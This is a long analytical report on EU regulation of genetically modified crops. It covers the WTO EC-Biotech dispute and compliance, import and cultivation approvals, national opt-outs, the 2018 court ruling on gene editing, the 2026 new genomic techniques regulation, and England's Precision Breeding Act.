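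The EU also asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of other international law, citing the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on the movement of living GM organisms between countries. The Protocol lets a country refuse an import even if the extent of the possible harm is scientifically uncertain.

The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and not a legal principle, because it had no single agreed formulation. The panel noted in its report, *European Communities* (WTO, 2006), that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as a principle of general or customary international law. It called the principle's legal status "unsettled" and declined to rule on it.

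Oliva and Zarrilli found this unconvincing, because the panel had already accepted that a general principle of law would be relevant to its interpretation. But even if the panel had ruled for the EU on this point, the bans might still have been unlawful, because the Appellate Body had held in the beef case that the precautionary principle does not justify measures that otherwise break the SPS Agreement.

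The panel rejected the argument from the Cartagena Protocol because not every WTO member had joined it. Under the Vienna Convention, which sets out how to interpret treaties, a tribunal must take account of other international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean every WTO member. The United States had not signed the Protocol, while Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it. The Protocol also came into force only on 11 September 2003, two weeks after the WTO set up the panel. The panel said it could still consult such treaties for the ordinary meaning of a term, much as it would use a dictionary, but it saw no need to.

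On this interpretation, a single WTO member can keep an environmental treaty out of consideration by not joining it. In a trade-press report that the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale republished, the trade lawyer Brendan McGivern said that this had made the Vienna Convention provision "a dead letter" for environmental treaties. The broad interpretation did not change the outcome, because the Protocol bound none of the three complainants and would have been excluded even if "the parties" had meant only the four parties to the dispute. Countries that want to restrict a technology therefore cannot count on a treaty among themselves to protect them from a trade complaint by an exporter that has not joined it.

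### Compliance since 2006

WTO members adopted the panel's report on 21 November 2006. On 18 December, a large majority of the EU's 25 governments voted to let Austria keep its bans on two GM maize varieties. Only Britain, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Sweden supported the Commission's proposal to end the bans. The next day, the EU told the WTO that it intended to comply with the ruling.

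The parties agreed on a deadline of 21 November 2007, then moved it to 11 January 2008. Canada and Argentina extended it several more times, to 1 March 2009. Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010, both in return for regular talks with the EU on agricultural biotechnology.

The United States chose to keep open the option of retaliating. On 17 January 2008 it asked the WTO for permission to suspend trade concessions, which in practice usually means raising tariffs on the other side's goods. The EU objected, so the request went to arbitrators, who decide in such cases how much retaliation the trade loss would justify. The two sides then asked the arbitrators to stop work, as they had agreed three days before the request. USTR records that the arbitration has been suspended since 18 February 2008 and will remain so until the United States asks to resume it. The arbitrators therefore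 never had to test the industry's $300 million estimate.

The EU still reports on the case at the regular meetings of the Dispute Settlement Body, where WTO members supervise compliance. At the meeting of 21 April 2026, American officials said they were still advising the EU on how to "address the undue delays in its approval procedures" and complained that the Commission had "so far only authorized two products this year" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). They wanted final approval for every product that had completed EFSA's risk assessment.

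The EU's status report for July 2026 was the 210th addendum in the series. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026) records that the EU maintained that "the EU approval system is not covered by the DSB's recommendations and rulings". The EU also listed recent decisions on GM soybeans and maize. In the committee votes it described, governments had not reached a qualified majority for or against, as with Bt11 sweetcorn in 2004, and the Commission had adopted the decisions itself or was moving towards doing so.

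Both governments are partly right. The EU is correct that the panel did not review its approval system as a whole. But the panel did interpret the duty to avoid undue delay, which applies to new applications as much as to old ones. Whether any particular delay today is undue would depend on the reasons for it, which no panel has examined.

### Did the ruling reopen approvals?

In 2006, US Trade Representative Susan Schwab welcomed the ruling as a victory for "science-based policy-making". EU officials said it had little effect on their system because approvals had already resumed. Both reactions appear in an article reprinted in Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*.

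The dates support the EU's position, since the Commission approved Bt11 sweetcorn 28 months before the WTO published the ruling. By September 2006, an EU spokesman counted ten approvals since the panel's creation, with 30 more applications under examination. In its interim report of February 2006, the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium because it considered the moratorium over. At the complainants' request, it added one to the final report, but asked the EU to correct the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. In March 2006, Wüger anticipated that the EU might lose the case and still be able to argue that it had already complied.

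While the case was pending, the biotechnology industry association EuropaBio disputed that the moratorium was over, arguing that most products "remain stalled at various stages of the approval process" (*EuropaBio Q&A on the WTO trade dispute over genetically modified products*, carried by Times Higher Education). This is a reasonable objection to calling the system fully functional in 2004, but it does not support the claim that the ruling restarted approvals, because the first approvals came before the ruling.

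The complaint, though, is more likely than the ruling to have had some influence, since a lawsuit can change a government's behaviour before anyone rules on it. The Commission plainly had the case in mind when it decided to approve the sweetcorn.

But the Commission had been trying to restart approvals since 2000, long before the complaint. The complaint probably strengthened the Commission's resolve and may have brought the first approval forward. The new labelling and traceability rules also arrived less than a year after the complaint, so there is no good way to tell how much difference the complaint made.

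The ruling had even less effect on European fields, where MON 810 is still the only GM crop grown. The complainants were exporters, and they could get much of what they wanted from approvals that let their harvests into Europe as food and animal feed.

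## Why did so few GM crops reach European fields after approvals resumed?

Since 2004 the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import but only one for cultivation. Belgium's biosafety service (biosafety.be), in *EU regulatory framework on biosafety*, lists only two cultivation authorisations: MON 810 maize in 1998, before the moratorium, and the Amflora starch potato in 2010. A court struck down Amflora's authorisation in 2013, leaving only MON 810.

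The import list is far longer. *Authorisation Status of Genetically Modified Plants in the European Community* (2025), which the testing company Eurofins compiled from the EU register and other databases, showed 65 authorised "events" in September 2025. An event is a particular insertion of DNA into a plant's genome. The 65 were spread across five crops: 30 in maize, 16 in soybeans, 11 in cotton, seven in oilseed rape and one in sugar beet. Eurofins' *Current approvals of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the EU* (2026) shows that by late September 2026 the Commission had approved five more and six had dropped off the list, so about 64 remained. These counts omit varieties that breeders make by crossing one GM plant with another, so the number of approved products is higher.

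### How an import gets through

A maize that the Commission approved in June 2026 is a typical case. Corteva, an American seed company, crossed three GM lines to make a plant that survives the weedkillers glyphosate, glufosinate and 2,4-D. The dates come from the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP202216 x NK603 x DAS-40278-9 and its sub-combinations* (2026), a resolution opposing the approval:

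1. On 10 March 2023 Corteva's Belgian subsidiary applied to sell the maize for food, animal feed and other uses, but not to grow it.
2. On 30 October 2025 EFSA concluded that the maize was as safe as its conventional counterpart.
3. On 27 April 2026 a committee of national officials voted on the Commission's proposal and reached no qualified majority for or against it.
4. On 2 June an appeal committee, in which governments vote a second time, ended the same way.
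5. On 29 June the Commission approved the maize.

A qualified majority now requires at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Abstentions still help to block such a majority. Belgium normally abstains because its two main regions, Flanders and Wallonia, often fail to agree, according to Castaldi's 2025 report for the US Department of Agriculture, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*.

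Corteva waited 1,207 days for its approval, 965 of them before EFSA finished its assessment. The final decision came only 63 days after the first vote. The political deadlock, which held up every application during the moratorium, now delays an importer by a couple of months.

This is because the Commission is willing to decide alone. Since the rules changed in 2011, it must make a decision when a newer application is deadlocked, but it no longer has to approve the product. The Commission explained that it "had a legal obligation to decide" when it authorised one GM maize and renewed three other authorisations in December 2025 (European Commission, *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025).

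The European Parliament objects to this practice. Its *Resolution on the Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1443* (2026), which opposed the approval of the Corteva maize, passed by 417 votes to 167. Parliament had adopted 74 similar objections between 2014 and 2024 and about two dozen more since, none of which bound the Commission. Members complained that EFSA had required no long-term toxicity studies and that the EU was admitting crops grown with glufosinate, a weedkiller EU farmers may not use because its approval expired in 2018. In 2020 Parliament backed a rule that would forbid the Commission to approve a GM product without a qualified majority of governments in favour. National governments have not agreed to it. If they did, most import approvals would probably stop, because governments rarely reach such a majority.

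### Are European approvals slow?

GM crop approvals take years in both the EU and the United States. *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) reports that EU approval took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years, between 1996 and 2015. The US average was 2,467 days, or almost seven years, between 1998 and 2015, up from 1,321 days in the preceding decade.

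These figures are measured from different starting points, so they don't establish that the EU is faster. The American figure includes the field trials a developer carries out before asking regulators to release the crop. The European figure starts when the company submits its application, which must already contain the safety studies. In *Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops*, Smart (2022) divides the European process into the application to a member state, EFSA's assessment and the political decision, with no field-trial stage.

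The approvals also allow different things. An American developer that completes the process can normally sell the seed to farmers, while most European approvals cover only imports. The European average includes only crops that the EU approved, so it leaves out cultivation applications that never reached a decision. The study is therefore decent evidence that the EU has a working, if slow, import procedure, but it doesn't measure well how hard it is to get a crop into European fields.

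### Maize 1507 and the Amflora potato

After a national authority makes an initial assessment of the environmental risks, an application to grow a crop goes through the same kind of votes. But the Commission has been much less willing to break a deadlock over cultivation. It has reasons to approve imports that don't apply to planting, because European livestock farmers depend on foreign feed and exporting countries have already taken the EU to the WTO once. A cultivation approval has fewer powerful supporters, and it puts the Commission in direct conflict with governments that have banned GM crops at home.

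The longest dispute concerns maize 1507, which resists the European corn borer and some other moth larvae. EUbusiness' *EU policies on the cultivation and imports of GMOs* (2013), which reproduces a Commission briefing, gives the history. The American company Pioneer applied to grow the maize in 2001. EFSA first gave a favourable opinion in 2005, but the Commission did not put the maize to a vote, and in 2007 Pioneer sued it for failing to act. The court closed the case after the Commission sent a proposal to the committee in February 2009. The committee deadlocked. The Commission then had to pass the proposal to ministers but did not, and Pioneer sued again in 2010. By 2012 EFSA had issued six favourable opinions.

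On 26 September 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application to grow maize 1507. The Commission sent the proposal to ministers that November. The application was old enough to fall under the rule that a deadlock meant approval. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, too few for a qualified majority against it. The Commission still did not approve it. Companies may import maize 1507 into the EU, but farmers there may not grow it.

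The Commission did use its power to approve the Amflora potato for cultivation in March 2010, on an application dating from 1996. The German chemical company BASF had designed the potato to produce starch for industry, mainly paper-making. Austria, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland banned it. Farmers grew none after 2011, and BASF stopped selling Amflora in Europe in January 2012, as it moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States.

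Hungary also challenged the approval in court, and in December 2013 the General Court annulled it on procedural grounds. The Commission had obtained a further opinion from EFSA and changed its proposals for the potato without putting the new versions to the national committees. Within the previous three months, the same court had faulted the Commission for holding back another crop.

### Why companies stopped asking

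In July 2013, before either judgment, Monsanto, the American company that developed MON 810, announced that it would withdraw its pending applications to grow GM maize, soybeans and sugar beet in the EU because it saw no commercial prospects for them there. It kept its application to renew MON 810's approval and said it would continue to seek import approvals.

The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on EU's policies on GMOs* (2015) lists only eight cultivation applications pending in April 2015, including the renewal of MON 810. Another 58 applications were pending for food and feed uses.

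Companies had a stronger commercial reason to seek EU approval for imports than for cultivation. A company that sells seed to farmers in Brazil or the United States needs EU import approval, or those farmers risk losing a large customer for their harvest. It can get that approval without offering the seed to European farmers. A cultivation approval earns money only through seed sales to European farmers, and several large countries had banned the one GM crop on offer. For example, Morrison (2026), in *BASF’s Nemasphere trait highlights Europe’s biotech divide despite EU import approval*, reports that the EU has cleared BASF's nematode-resistant soybean for import but that the crop has no near-term prospect of cultivation there.

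The EU has hardly ever formally refused a GM crop. Cultivation approvals have been scarce since about 2013 partly because companies stopped applying after they saw what happened to 1507 and Amflora.

### The 2015 opt-out

The national safeguard bans stayed in place after the WTO ruling. By November 2013 eight countries had banned growing MON 810: Austria, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland. France had also banned it, but its highest administrative court annulled the ban that August. EFSA had found no scientific basis for any of the bans referred to it.

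In 2010 the Commission proposed to stop requiring scientific reasons for such bans. Parliament supported the idea in 2011, but a minority of governments blocked it for years. The EU adopted it in March 2015 as Directive 2015/412. While an application to grow a GM crop is pending, a government can now ask for the authorisation to exclude its territory. After the EU has authorised the crop, the government can ban it without claiming that it is dangerous, for reasons such as agricultural policy, land use, socio-economic effects or the difficulty of keeping GM and conventional crops apart. The directive covers only cultivation, so governments cannot use it to block imports.

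Eighteen of today's 27 member states asked to exclude all or part of their territory from the MON 810 authorisation, by Inf'OGM's count. France, whose government had given the original consent in 1998, asked to exclude the whole country. In Belgium, Wallonia opted out but Flanders did not. The nine states that did not opt out were the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden, according to Guerrero (2025) in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture report on Spain.

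Supporters of GM crops had some hope that the directive would break the deadlock, since a government that can ban a crop from its own fields has less reason to block it in other countries. Spain at first worried about the directive's effects on the EU's common market and on compliance with WTO rules, but it eventually voted in favour. Guerrero thinks it probably did so to help new crops get approved. The EU has not approved any GM crop for cultivation since the directive took effect.

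The opt-outs may even have made it harder to decide whether to renew MON 810's authorisation. If the 18 governments voted against renewal, they would have a qualified majority, since Inf'OGM puts their weight in the Council at 71.5 percent or more, and the authorisation would lapse. They might not all vote that way, because the renewal could exclude their territories too. But the Commission had little reason to test this with a vote, because an authorisation whose holder applied for renewal on time stays valid until the EU decides. Ten years after Monsanto applied, the EU still had not decided, so the same slowness that kept maize 1507 out of European fields has allowed farmers to keep growing MON 810.

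Opponents also argued against renewal on environmental grounds. Teosinte, a wild relative of maize, had appeared in Spain, where it could acquire the insect-resistance gene by crossing with MON 810. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament argued that an official opinion on this risk rested on "shaky assumptions" and too little data. It wanted a new moratorium on both imports and cultivation.

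### Who still grows GM maize

Spanish farmers planted almost 70,000 hectares of MON 810 in 2025, about 95 percent of the EU's GM crop area, according to Guerrero. Portugal had the rest. The EU total was around 74,000 hectares, half the nearly 150,000 the Commission reported for 2013. The table compares 2025 with 2012, using the country figures in EUbusiness. The Portuguese figure for 2025 is calculated from Guerrero's percentages.

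| Country | Hectares in 2012 | Hectares in 2025 | Opted out in 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 116,306 | Almost 70,000 | No |
| Portugal | 9,278 | About 3,700 | No |
| Czech Republic | 3,052 | 0 | No |
| Romania | 217 | 0 | No |
| Slovakia | 189 | 0 | No |

None of these five countries opted out, so new bans cannot have caused the decline since 2012. Although the crop remained legal, Czech, Romanian and Slovak farmers stopped planting it, and farmers in Spain and Portugal planted much less.

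### How much of this is due to the law?

The corn borer explains much of the pattern. Guerrero reports that the pest is endemic in the Ebro valley in north-eastern Spain, where farmers grow on average 75 percent of the country's GM maize. Finland, Ireland, Estonia and Sweden also declined to opt out, but they grow little maize of any kind, so their decision had almost no practical effect.

Water supply also affects how much maize Spanish farmers plant. Spain's total maize area reached a low in the 2023/24 season, when reservoirs were short of water and farmers preferred sunflowers, which need less irrigation, or more profitable crops such as nuts and olives. The GM maize area also reached a low in 2023 and has since stabilised.

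The age of the product is another reason. Guerrero calls MON 810 obsolete and says seed companies have less and less incentive to serve what has become a niche market. The law caused much of this commercial problem, because the EU approved for cultivation none of the newer varieties that helped raise American use of Bt maize, so European farmers could not switch to them. Approving maize 1507 would have given growers in the Ebro valley an alternative, but would have done little for regions without the corn borer.

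Food companies' refusal to use GM ingredients also reduces demand for GM crops. Most manufacturers in Spain have removed these ingredients to avoid labelling their products as GM, and mills that make food from maize contract with farmers for non-GM grain. Food-quality conventional maize therefore sells for more, and Guerrero finds that farmers are planting a larger share of it. The effects of law and demand are again hard to separate, because manufacturers were avoiding a label that the law required and that hurt them mainly because customers were suspicious of GM food.

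But this refusal can explain only part of the gap, because most GM crops used in Europe become animal feed. Practically all Spanish feed contains imported GM soy and carries a GM label by default, so farmers lose nothing by selling Bt maize to feed mills. Farmers in other countries could do the same if they had GM crops worth growing and permission to grow them.

These causes overlap in Flanders, where farmers may legally plant MON 810 but none do. Castaldi attributes this to the EU's approval rules, local rules for keeping GM and conventional crops apart, and farmers' expectation that consumers would object. Spain's only national rule for keeping the crops apart requires a 20-metre strip along the French border. Spanish farmers have both relatively few formalities and a serious corn borer problem, so a comparison with Flanders cannot show which matters more.

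The law is therefore a rather weak explanation for the small area planted with MON 810, at least in countries that never banned it. It better explains the absence of herbicide-tolerant crops, which are useful wherever there are weeds. Farmers across the EU might have planted herbicide-tolerant soybeans or sugar beet if they had been allowed to.

Romania is the nearest thing to a test of whether regulation kept GM crops out of European fields. Its farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares of herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 2006, the year before the country joined the EU. They had to stop when it joined because the EU had not authorised any GM soybean for cultivation, even though their weeds and customers were the same as the year before.

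## Did the European rules hold when gene editing arrived?

The EU passed its main law on GM organisms in 2001, eleven years before Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, the best-known tool for gene editing. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covered gene-edited plants. In 2026 the EU decided to exempt many of them, but the exemption will not apply until July 2028.

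### The 2018 ruling

The case began with a dispute over herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape that breeders had produced by mutagenesis, which means changing a plant's own DNA without inserting a gene from another organism. France exempted all plants produced this way from its GM rules. The Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other associations asked the government to end the exemption and ban the crop. They sued when the government did not act, and in October 2016 France's highest administrative court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

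Directive 2001/18 exempts plants made by "mutagenesis", in an annex that does not distinguish old methods from new ones. The French government wanted to keep the exemption broad. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the government argued that the new methods produced mutations similar to spontaneous ones and that breeders could remove unintended changes by crossing. It also said that any risk came from how farmers used the crops.

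The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a broad exemption on 25 July 2018. Its press release, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), gives the Court's reasoning. All organisms produced by mutagenesis are legally GM, because mutagenesis alters DNA in a way that does not occur naturally. The exemption covers only methods that breeders have conventionally used and that have a long safety record. Newer methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, since they can achieve the same effects and produce new varieties far faster than older mutagenesis. Exempting them would therefore defeat the directive's purpose and disregard the precautionary principle.

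The Court did not find that gene-edited plants were harmful. It relied partly on their lack of a safety record, which is hard to build in Europe while the law keeps the plants out of most fields. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who was growing a gene-edited cabbage, told the journal Nature, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (quoted by EU Law Analysis (2018)). Small farmers' groups were delighted, and European Coordination Via Campesina's *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018) called the ruling "a historic victory".

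### How the EU changed the law

In November 2019 national governments asked the Commission to study the consequences of the ruling. The study, published in 2021, concluded that the GM rules were "not fit for the purpose" of regulating plants made by certain new genomic techniques (NGTs), the EU's term for gene editing and some related methods. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) repeats the study's main arguments: the safety requirements could be out of proportion to the risks of some of these plants, and the rules were hard to enforce because no laboratory can tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence.

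The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and Parliament adopted its position in April 2024. Governments took longer to agree. According to a Council of the EU paper, Poland, which chaired the talks in early 2025, considered patents "the main outstanding issue". Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025.

Eighteen of the 27 governments, representing about 66 percent of the EU's population, backed the agreed text, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. They needed 65 percent, so one medium-sized country could have blocked the law by changing sides. Eighteen countries had opted out of growing MON 810, a GM maize, so at least nine of them must have backed the gene-editing law.

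Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. Regulation 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, as the European Commission notes on its website, gene-edited plants remain under the existing GM rules.

### The two categories

The regulation covers plants in which breeders changed the existing DNA at a chosen place, or inserted DNA from a plant that conventional breeders could have crossed with the crop. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as the bacterial gene in Bt maize, stay under the older GM laws.

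Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must meet these conditions:

- A targeted substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides, the single "letters" of DNA. Deletions may be of any length.
- Each protein-coding sequence has no more than three such changes.
- Longer pieces of DNA come from plants that breeders could have used anyway, and do not interrupt one of the crop's own genes unless the resulting combination already exists in those plants.
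- The plant has no more than 20 changes per copy of its genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may have up to 120.

If breeders make a potato resistant to a disease by deleting part of one of its own genes, it would normally fall in category 1. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists disease-resistant potatoes among the products already available or well advanced outside the EU.

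The regulation excludes plants from category 1 if they tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape would therefore fall in category 2 even if its breeders had edited only a single nucleotide. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and insecticidal crops can harm pollinators.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Older GM crops |
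|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before sale | No, only a check of the criteria | Yes, adapted to the plant | Yes |
| Role of national governments | Object or advise | Vote on approval | Vote on approval |
| GM label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes, "NGT-1" | Yes, as GM | Yes, as GM |
| National cultivation bans under GM law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | Banned, but accidental traces allowed | Banned | Banned |

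The largest practical change is to the approval procedure. A company that wants to sell a category 1 plant sends its evidence to EFSA, which has 30 working days to check it. The Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision, and governments can no longer deadlock the vote because their committee only advises. By comparison, Corteva's GM maize took more than three years. Governments still vote on category 2 plants as before, though EFSA must normally give its opinion within six months, or four if the plant has a trait the EU wants to encourage, such as drought tolerance.

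The title of AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) overstates the change. The preamble to the new rules states that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause the same problems "regardless of the breeding technique", but a breeder who obtains the same tolerance with radiation or chemicals rather than gene editing is still exempt from the GM rules.

The reform does not ease the rules for older GM crops. According to its preamble, there is "no indication" that those rules need to change, and the two excluded traits dominate the world market for GM crops. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also notes that the EU still has no pathway for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

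### The dispute over patents

The regulation treats a category 1 plant as equivalent to a conventional one, but the plant's developer may be able to patent it. European law does not allow patents on plants bred only by natural processes such as crossing. Breeders feared that patents would keep them from using edited plants to develop new varieties. Farmers could also face infringement claims if pollen from a patented crop reached their fields.

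The final text leaves patents in place but requires an applicant for category 1 status to declare any relevant patents it knows of and, if it owns them, whether it will license them on fair terms. Nobody verifies these declarations. The Commission must oversee a voluntary code of conduct and assess the effect of patents one year after the first products reach the market. If it finds serious problems, it is supposed to propose binding rules "where appropriate", so the compromise mostly postponed the dispute.

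### Lawsuits and the opponents' case

GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (September 2026) reports that Slovakia is challenging the regulation in the Court of Justice and that Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, a German organic plant-breeding association, has brought a case with others in the General Court. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, cited health fears and said the matter was once again only about business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). Teraz.sk's *Aktivisti vítajú rozhodnutie vlády žalovať euronariadenie o NGT* (2026) reports that campaigners who had urged him to sue argue that the law breaches the precautionary principle, consumer rights and international agreements. Slovakia did not opt out of MON 810 in 2015, so countries' positions have shifted in both directions.

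The 2018 ruling helps the challengers less than it seems to, because the Court was interpreting a directive, which lawmakers can change. To overturn the new regulation, Slovakia must show that it conflicts with a higher rule, such as the precautionary principle in the EU treaties.

But the regulation leaves part of the Court's reasoning unanswered. The judges counted the speed of the new methods as a source of risk, whereas the regulation's preamble lists their "fairly easy and speedy applicability" among the benefits. The category 1 test examines plants one at a time, so it cannot detect risks from many new varieties arriving together. It also measures how much DNA has changed, which is a poor predictor of the change's effects. Supporters can reply that conventional breeding also alters a great deal of DNA without any special assessment, and that food law still requires one if a category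 1 food has a significantly different composition.

The complaint about labelling is harder to dismiss. Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe told AgNavigator that the law creates "invisible and undetectable" plants with no labelling or traceability. He exaggerates, since seed must carry a label and a public database will list every approved plant. But shoppers will see no label, and food companies that want to avoid edited ingredients will often have to rely on paperwork because tests cannot detect them. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* describes a coalition of breeders, farmers and food businesses who fear for the GM-free trade for these reasons. Losing that trade would hurt them even if every edited plant were safe.

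### England's Precision Breeding Act

England loosened its rules sooner. Under the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, the rules for other GM organisms do not apply to "precision bred" organisms, whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding. Regulations allowing farmers to grow and sell such plants came into force in late 2025, according to *Meet your new gene edited food* (Portas, 2026). The regulations do not apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and do not require the food to be labelled.

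Opponents took the government to court over the missing labels. In June 2026 a High Court judge ruled that ministers had been wrongly advised about their powers to require labelling and traceability (Case, 2026, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*). The judge also found that ministers had not properly assessed the impact of the change (FarmingUK, 2026, *Gene-edited food labelling row returns after court ruling*). GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid* reports that the farm ministry decided within weeks to keep its policy. A further hearing on what the government must do about the ruling was due in November 2026 (Case, 2026, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*).

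Britain was also negotiating closer alignment with EU food and farming rules, and wanted an exemption that would let England keep developing gene-edited crops. Clarke (2026), in *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk*, thought the judgment could weaken Britain's position in the talks.

England allowed farmers to grow these crops more than two and a half years before the EU will. It had inherited the same GM law and 2018 ruling, but after Brexit it did not need other governments to agree to a change. The gap is a very rough measure of how much the EU's decision-making prolonged the restriction.

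### What ended the restriction

Supporters of the EU reform mostly cited competitiveness, food security and crops that could cope with a changing climate. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and agricultural co-operatives, called the reform a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Other countries had already adopted looser rules, which strengthened the argument that European breeders were falling behind.

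These considerations probably helped, but they cannot fully explain the change because most of them also applied to older GM crops. Favourable scientific advice was not enough either, as the case of maize 1507 had shown.

Gene editing differed from earlier GM crops in two ways. EFSA's advice supported treating some edited plants like conventional ones, so governments could relax the rules for them without reversing their position on GM crops. Inspectors also could not reliably enforce the old rules against edited plants that were indistinguishable from ordinary varieties, whether grown in Europe or imported. The 2018 ruling helped bring about its own reversal, because it settled the legal position and only lawmakers could then change it.

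Unless the courts intervene, the restriction on category 1 plants will end on 17 July 2028, almost ten years after it began on 25 July 2018. The full delay is longer, because seed companies will need more time after 2028 to bring varieties to market, and uncertainty about the law may have deterred some developers before 2018. The restriction on herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants has no end date, which gives developers who want to sell seed in Europe a reason to work on other traits.

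## Did research and farming move to other countries?

Some GM crop research left Europe after 1998, but the evidence that research ended is stronger than the evidence that it moved. Europe had very little GM farming that could move. Farmers in the Americas were already planting GM crops on a large scale when the EU stopped approvals, and European livestock farmers have bought part of the harvest ever since.

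### Field trials

A company has to test a GM crop outdoors before it can apply to sell it in the EU. It first notifies the country where it wants to plant, and that country sends a summary to a database at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The moratorium did not forbid these trials, but companies that did not expect approval had little reason to pay for them.

Companies and research institutes notified regulators of 254 GM field trials in Europe in 1998 and 61 in 2001, a fall of 76 percent. Lheureux and Menrad attributed this mainly to the moratorium in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (2004). They classified all 1,687 notifications in the database as of February 2002 by crop, trait and type of applicant. They assumed that applicants carried out every trial they notified, so the figures are more reliable for planned trials than for trials actually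 planted.

A Nature Biotechnology article that GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003) put the fall in field trials at 87 percent, using an estimate of 33 trials for 2002. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) later counted 56 trials in 2002, rising to 111 in 2007, though about 30 of the 2007 trials were in countries that had joined the EU since 2004.

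The recovery did not last. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, found that notifications fell by 89 percent over the eight years to 2018, to about ten a year. This was far below the moratorium's lowest year, even though the EU had resumed approvals long before. Companies seem to have returned when they thought they might sell seed in Europe, and given up when cultivation approvals remained blocked.

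National authorities in six European countries approved 27 trials in 2025, according to VLOG's *Focus on Contamination Risks*. VLOG represents the German non-GM food trade, which watches the trials because stray pollen or seed could contaminate its supplies. Gene editing probably accounts for much of the increase since 2018. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), a briefing from Testbiotech, a German institute critical of genetic engineering, counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants in Europe, including Britain, since 2016. It reports very few recent applications for trials of older kinds of GM plant.

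The United States is the obvious place to look for the missing trials. Developers there ran 900 to 1,100 trials a year in the early 2000s. The American and European counts are not directly comparable, because American developers had to notify every year, while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. The 193 notifications a year that Europe lost between 1998 and 2001 would therefore equal roughly 500 a year in the American count.

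If most of those trials had moved to the United States, the American total should have risen by about half. Instead, it peaked at 1,141 in 2002 and had fallen to 867 by 2007, so there is no sign of a large move across the Atlantic. A smaller move could have happened without being visible in these totals, and some trials may have gone to South America or Asia, where Lheureux and Menrad also reported growth.

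Relocation looks more plausible for plants that make medicines. Europe had only 16 trials of such plants between 1991 and 2001, although they accounted for 11 percent of the GM projects in European laboratories. The US government issued 198 permits for them between 1991 and mid-2002, and developers ran most of the trials after 1998. Even for these plants, nobody has traced projects from a European laboratory to an American field.

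More recent evidence is also limited. Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, report that French researchers and companies had to move trials to Britain or Argentina because France has had no GM field trial since 2013. But they found no general trend of European laboratories moving trials abroad, and concluded that most had not run any or had not yet published the results. They based this on 33 academic articles about gene-edited plants, which would miss most company trials.

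### Cancelled projects

In March 2003 the Commission published a survey of GM research at companies, universities and public institutes across Europe. Researchers sent them questionnaires and interviewed some in person between February and April 2002. Of all respondents, 39 percent had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. Among private companies the figure was 61 percent, according to the Commission press release that Times Higher Education printed as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003).

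Companies that dropped projects most often blamed unclear law, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22 percent of survey respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Up to a quarter of universities and public institutes had also dropped projects, and they tended to cite a lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work. The survey had no comparison group outside Europe. Companies everywhere abandon research projects, so some of these cancellations would have happened under any law.

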